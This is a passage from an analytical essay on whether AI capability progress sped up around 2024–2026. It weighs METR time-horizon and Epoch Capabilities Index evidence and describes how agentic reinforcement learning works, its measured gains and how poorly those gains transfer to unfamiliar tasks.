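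Errors in the human times could distort the horizons too. METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as known exactly, although some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for this uncertainty and for failed attempts. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

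A more basic objection is that AI ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of acceleration need a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure provides one. Ten ECI points near the top may represent more or less improvement than ten near the bottom. Stretching the lower part of the scale could turn an accelerating trend into a steady one.

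This is a serious problem for the change in rate, but not for the jump. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and no non-reasoning model in the comparison scored higher until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Stretching the scale cannot change which model scored higher, so o1-mini's five-and-a-half-month lead doesn't depend on the unit, but it does depend on the accuracy of the scores, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap.

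The subject matter is also narrow. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that accelerated in its study consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Agent benchmarks also need automatic checks, so they could favor easily checked work too, even when their tasks look quite different from programming and mathematics.

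Recent results outside programming and mathematics can show fast progress without showing whether it sped up. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game requires long planning and many correct clicks, but those six months are too recent to provide a baseline from before reasoning models.

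### Evidence of a further speed-up in 2026

The strongest claim of a second acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this acceleration would be in addition to the one in 2024.

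The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

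The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a single jump much less plausible. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

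*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If so, we can learn little from 2026 evidence about what reasoning training did in 2024, even if the speed-up is real.

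Epoch AI's public records show a smaller speedup. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year. As of October 23, 2026, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as sharing the record of 169. The best score has therefore risen by about 18 points a year since GPT-5 Pro, or 1.2 times the earlier rate.

The increase could easily come from the choice of dates. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the reasoning models' records up to June 2026, and every record lies within about 2 points of it. GPT-5 Pro was 2 points below the line. The October record was about 2 points above the line's projection of 167, within the 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 173. In mid-August, no model in the table had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score and the record was 2 points below the line, so an analyst might have suspected a slowdown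 then.

Trends based on a single company's releases are even less stable. Google's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 155 in February 2026 to only 157 in early September, then to 166 in October with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's progress would have looked slow in September and very fast a month later.

In early 2026, time horizon estimates became too imprecise to resolve the question. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. These point estimates imply that the horizon more than doubled in that time, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and had to guess how long many of them would take a human. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

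METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which on this scale means steady doubling, not necessarily faster growth. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

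Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short in designing experiments and interpreting results. Neither test has earlier scores, so they can't show whether judgment is improving faster than before.

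## Separating reinforcement learning from other causes

Reinforcement learning usually raises agents' scores when researchers keep the model, the tools and the test the same. In most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on web search, computer use and customer service, it added between 0.1 and 0.6 log-odds, or about one to five months of progress at the pace of the OSWorld and BrowseComp records. It therefore probably caused part of the jump in early 2025. There is much less evidence that it permanently made scores rise faster, and its benefits shrink on tasks unlike the ones in training.

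### One round of training

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained customer-service agents on the 165 original τ-bench tasks. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent gets a shop's or airline's policy, its functions and a working database. GPT-4o plays the customer.
2. The agent attempts the same task eight times, with up to 30 turns per attempt. Some randomness in its choices makes the attempts differ.
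3. A program checks whether the agent completed the task correctly.
4. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
5. The training software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model, so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones.

The size of the adjustment depends on each attempt's advantage,

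A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update ignores the customer's messages and the database's output, because the agent didn't write them.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so training barely changes the probability of an action that appears in every attempt. The model learns mainly from the points where good and bad attempts differ. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models, gives an example in which the user wants to hide the "Get Messages" button in the email program Thunderbird. Two attempts start with the same five actions. One then hides the whole bar that contains the button, while the other opens the bar's menu and unticks only that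 button. The checker rewards only the second attempt.

### Checkable tasks and rare rewards

Browsing questions with a known answer suit this method because a short answer is quick to check, however the agent found it. Database tasks suit it because a program can inspect the final records. There is no equally simple way to check a strategy memo.

Training on the live web is harder. According to *WebSailor-V2* (2025), which describes a web-search agent, search services are expensive, limit requests and return inconsistent results. A broken tool can make a good attempt fail and teach the model the wrong lesson. The agent's developers therefore ran their early experiments on an offline copy of Wikipedia.

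Long tasks are hard to learn from because success is rare at first. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task and makes attempts in groups of eight, every attempt fails in 92% of groups. All the rewards in those groups are zero, so no attempt scores higher than another and the model learns nothing from them. With a 30% chance, only 6% of groups fail completely. Developers usually start with supervised training on worked examples to address this. The NorthCUA team also chose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

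Even a successful attempt doesn't show which steps mattered. This problem is called credit assignment, and *SuffiCE* (2026) names it and exploration as the two main challenges of agentic reinforcement learning. The search agent in *REDSearcher* (2026) averaged about 100 tool calls per attempt before reinforcement learning, and with that many calls, a single reward at the end gives very little information about any one of them.

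Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in. In *Glasseek* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter search agent scored 55.5% on a sample of BrowseComp after supervised training. Plain reinforcement learning then lowered its score by 8.5 points, because many attempts exceeded that limit and made training unstable.

### Other causes that could raise scores

Base models, visual perception, scaffolds and test-time compute were all improving while agentic training spread. The experiments below indicate roughly how much such changes can matter. The scaffold and supervised-training results come from desktop agents trained in *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

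| Change | Test | Scores | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold lets GPT-4o call ready-made functions as well as click | OSWorld | 11.2% to 26.2% | 1.0 |
| Supervised training of Qwen2.5-14B on examples | OSWorld | 15.2% to 31.9% | 1.0 |
| Text limit of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 for WebSailor-V2 | BrowseComp | About 16% to 35.3% | About 1 |
| Same training on a 32-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion one (MUA-RL) | τ²-bench retail | 49.8% to 67.3% | 0.7 |

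These examples don't show how much each cause contributed to the record scores, because they come from separate studies of particular systems. But all four gains are larger than 0.6 log-odds, the most that reinforcement learning added in the before-and-after table below. Reinforcement learning added more than that in some other experiments, which tested agents on tasks like the ones they had trained on.

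Models could also learn to click more accurately without much reinforcement learning. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), supervised training brought two small models to average accuracies of 66.4% and 69.2% at locating buttons and other controls. Reinforcement learning then added 2.0 and 1.3 points. This skill could therefore have improved a lot in 2024 without any agentic reinforcement learning.

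Training on tasks like those in the benchmark is the hardest cause to separate, because it is often part of the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deep research, for example, was trained on tasks similar to BrowseComp's. Training on a benchmark's own questions doesn't always work, though. WebSailor-V2's developers got substantially worse results with BrowseComp questions than with their own synthetic ones. They suspect that the benchmark's questions were too few and too varied to learn from.

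The causes also interact. In *DeepDive* (2025), reinforcement learning added 5.8 points on BrowseComp to a 32-billion-parameter model but only 0.7 points to a 9-billion-parameter one. If better base models also make reinforcement learning more effective, there is no single correct way to divide the gains between them.

### The same model before and after training

Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative experiment. They tested Qwen3-32B with and without supervised training on examples, and with and without reinforcement learning, which gives all four combinations:

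| Training | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | Berkeley multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Examples only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 28.4% |

Reinforcement learning raised the retail score by 9 to 11 points and the airline score by 14 to 18, with or without the examples. But the agents had trained on the original versions of those tasks, so the scores partly measure performance on training material.

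The telecom tasks are a better test because they weren't in the training set. Reinforcement learning seems to have added 9 points after training on the examples, but most of that gain only made up for points the model had lost during that training. The fully trained model beat the untrained one by 3.5 points, well within the sampling error for 114 tasks. Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve results on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn function calls.

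Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains on retail and airline tasks, because Zhao and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning mode and the length of its responses hardly changed during training. WebSailor-V2 started from a reasoning model and still gained 10.9 points on BrowseComp. So agentic reinforcement learning can help models with or without trained reasoning.

The next table compares these results with others on web search and computer use, including results for a 7-billion-parameter model from *UltraCUA* (2025). Every model received supervised training before reinforcement learning began.

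| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL-32B | τ²-bench retail | 58.2% | 67.3% | 0.4 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | BrowseComp | 24.4% | 35.3% | 0.5 |
| DeepDive-32B | BrowseComp | 9.5% | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| DeepDive-9B | BrowseComp | 5.6% | 6.3% | 0.1 |
| REDSearcher | BrowseComp | 39.4% | 42.1% | 0.1 |
| Glasseek 9B, plain method | BrowseComp sample | 55.5% | 47.0% | −0.3 |
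| Qwen2.5-14B (ComputerRL) | OSWorld | 31.9% | 45.8% | 0.6 |
| UltraCUA-7B | Computer use | 27.0% | 28.9% | 0.1 |
| NorthCUA-Pro | OSWorld-Verified | 85.9% | 88.6% | 0.2 |
| NorthCUA-Pro | WebArena-Verified | 69.6% | 73.9% | 0.2 |

The NorthCUA team tested three model sizes on both benchmarks, and all six scores rose after reinforcement learning. Any one of the smaller gains could be noise, but all six scores would rise by chance less than 2% of the time if the results were independent and rises and falls were equally likely.

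Publication may also favour successes, since a team whose training failed has less reason to write about it. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) is an exception. It reports that Qwen3-8B's reward rose steadily during training on OSWorld tasks, but the model's score on the validation tasks barely changed.

Every gain in the table is smaller than the jump of 1.3 log-odds on Online-Mind2Web in early 2025. But the experiments may understate what reinforcement learning did for the leading agents, because the open models could first learn from stronger models, which a company at the frontier cannot do. Lai and colleagues took their initial examples from closed commercial models, some of which may have had agentic reinforcement learning themselves. Part of the apparent benefit of supervised training could therefore come from the reinforcement learning used to train those commercial models.

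For reasoning training, the closest thing to a controlled test is a pair of models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 are one such pair, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B from July 2025 are another. These are their scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

| Base model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 points |
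| Qwen3-235B | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 points |

Both differences are close to the jump of about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when reasoning models arrived, which is good evidence that reasoning training and the longer answers it produces caused the jump. The evidence is weaker for agents, because few of the benchmarks in the index involve using a computer. One reasoning model, an updated R1, did poorly on BrowseComp even with a search tool.

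### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer by training a model in one environment and testing it in four others. The environments were simple text-based ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
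| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the training environment and 3 points in each of the others. Training sometimes lowered scores in other environments. For example, after training in the grid world, the model's shopping score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

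Skills carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on the easy shopping tasks raised the score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. An agent's score can therefore rise sharply on a benchmark that shares an interface with its training tasks, even if the agent improves little on other software.

Training in several environments helps. Xi and colleagues found that models trained in one environment after another learned the new ones while forgetting little. *AgentRL* (2025) also reports poor transfer from training on a single task, but some improvement on unseen function-calling tests after training on five tasks. The kind of environment may matter too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found better transfer from environments that show the agent more information and require more planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw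 also helped, perhaps because the agent had to learn what to ignore.

There is some evidence that training transfers more broadly at larger scale. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments and reports that the gains extended to other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The result comes from the model's own developer, but it is a reason not to assume that the largest models transfer as poorly as small ones.

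### The timing argument

Epoch AI's best-fitting bent line for its index gets steeper in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which is evidence against reasoning models having caused the faster progress. Models without trained reasoning were also improving quickly that year. Their best score rose at a rate of 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, compared with 14 points a year for the later reasoning models.

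However, the date of the break is very uncertain. Its 90% interval covers almost a year and a half, and the estimated break in METR's time horizons comes six months later. The scores of individual models are uncertain too, so the rate of 12 points a year could easily be several points too high or too low.

A stronger reply is that a jump in scores moves the estimated break earlier, as happened with the invented benchmark A. The date when the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models cross is no better guide to when the break happened, because the lines can cross at a date when nothing changed. Starting the non-reasoning line with Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 moves the crossing from February 2024 to about April 2023, because it leaves the lines 4.9 points apart in September 2024, with rates that differ by only 3.4 points a year.

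Reinforcement learning may also have contributed before the first reasoning models came out. The comparison method that Zhao and colleagues used first appeared in early 2024, in DeepSeek's work on mathematics. Other companies could have been using similar training in models that didn't write out long reasoning. Such early use would fit an early break, but companies haven't published the dates needed to test it.

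The timing is stronger evidence against reinforcement learning on agent tasks as an explanation for the general speed-up, because OpenAI's first agents trained this way came out in January and February 2025, after both estimated breaks. Those dates fit the jump on Online-Mind2Web, but better timing evidence still couldn't isolate the cause. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

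### What developers have disclosed

The companies with the best agents have published little about the scale of their agent training. OpenAI's announcement of deep research, for example, gives neither the number of training tasks nor the amount of computation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's training went into browsing.

Developers of open models have disclosed more:

- *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks for reinforcement learning. The supervised stages before it used more than 100,000 recorded attempts with over 4 million steps.
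- Lai and colleagues built a system that can run several thousand virtual desktops at once.
- *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes training runs of several weeks on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, for a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Two weeks on those chips would be about 170,000 chip-hours.
- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in this stage of training, with all of its environments in use at the same time.

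NVIDIA published that account in December 2025, more than a year after o1-preview. Developers evidently adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, so a single date for the whole industry would be misleading. These figures can't substitute for the missing ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models set most of the records.

### The jump, the rate and the breadth of gains

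The evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the jump is moderately strong. Controlled experiments show that it can raise scores on search, desktop and customer-service tasks, and the two pairs of models suggest that reasoning training can raise scores too. But nobody has published a comparison, in the same scaffold, of a model like Operator's trained with and without agentic reinforcement learning. That comparison would settle how much reinforcement learning contributed to the best agents of early 2025.

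Some of the gain was probably in reliability. WebSailor-V2 reports how often its agent succeeded on a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in three. Reinforcement learning raised both rates on BrowseComp. On GAIA and another easier test, it mainly raised the single-attempt rate. There, the agent became more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do, an improvement that ends once it succeeds at them every time.

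The evidence that reinforcement learning caused a lasting increase in the rate of progress is weak. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the OSWorld score rose by 10.1 points before training stalled after several hundred steps. They then retrained the model on its own successful attempts to make its behaviour more varied, and ran a second phase of reinforcement learning. Together, these steps added only 3.8 points. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* suggests that larger models with more tasks may keep improving for longer. But to sustain a faster rate, developers would have to keep adding computation, better tasks or better methods with each generation, and a higher score from one training run can't show that they will.

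The evidence that gains spread from one kind of task to another is also weak. Companies can still produce broad improvement by training on many kinds of tasks, and scores on popular benchmarks would look much the same either way. The difference would appear on tasks that nobody has turned into a training environment. WeirdML V2, the only measure in Epoch AI's study on which progress didn't speed up, may be an example, but there is too little early data to be sure.
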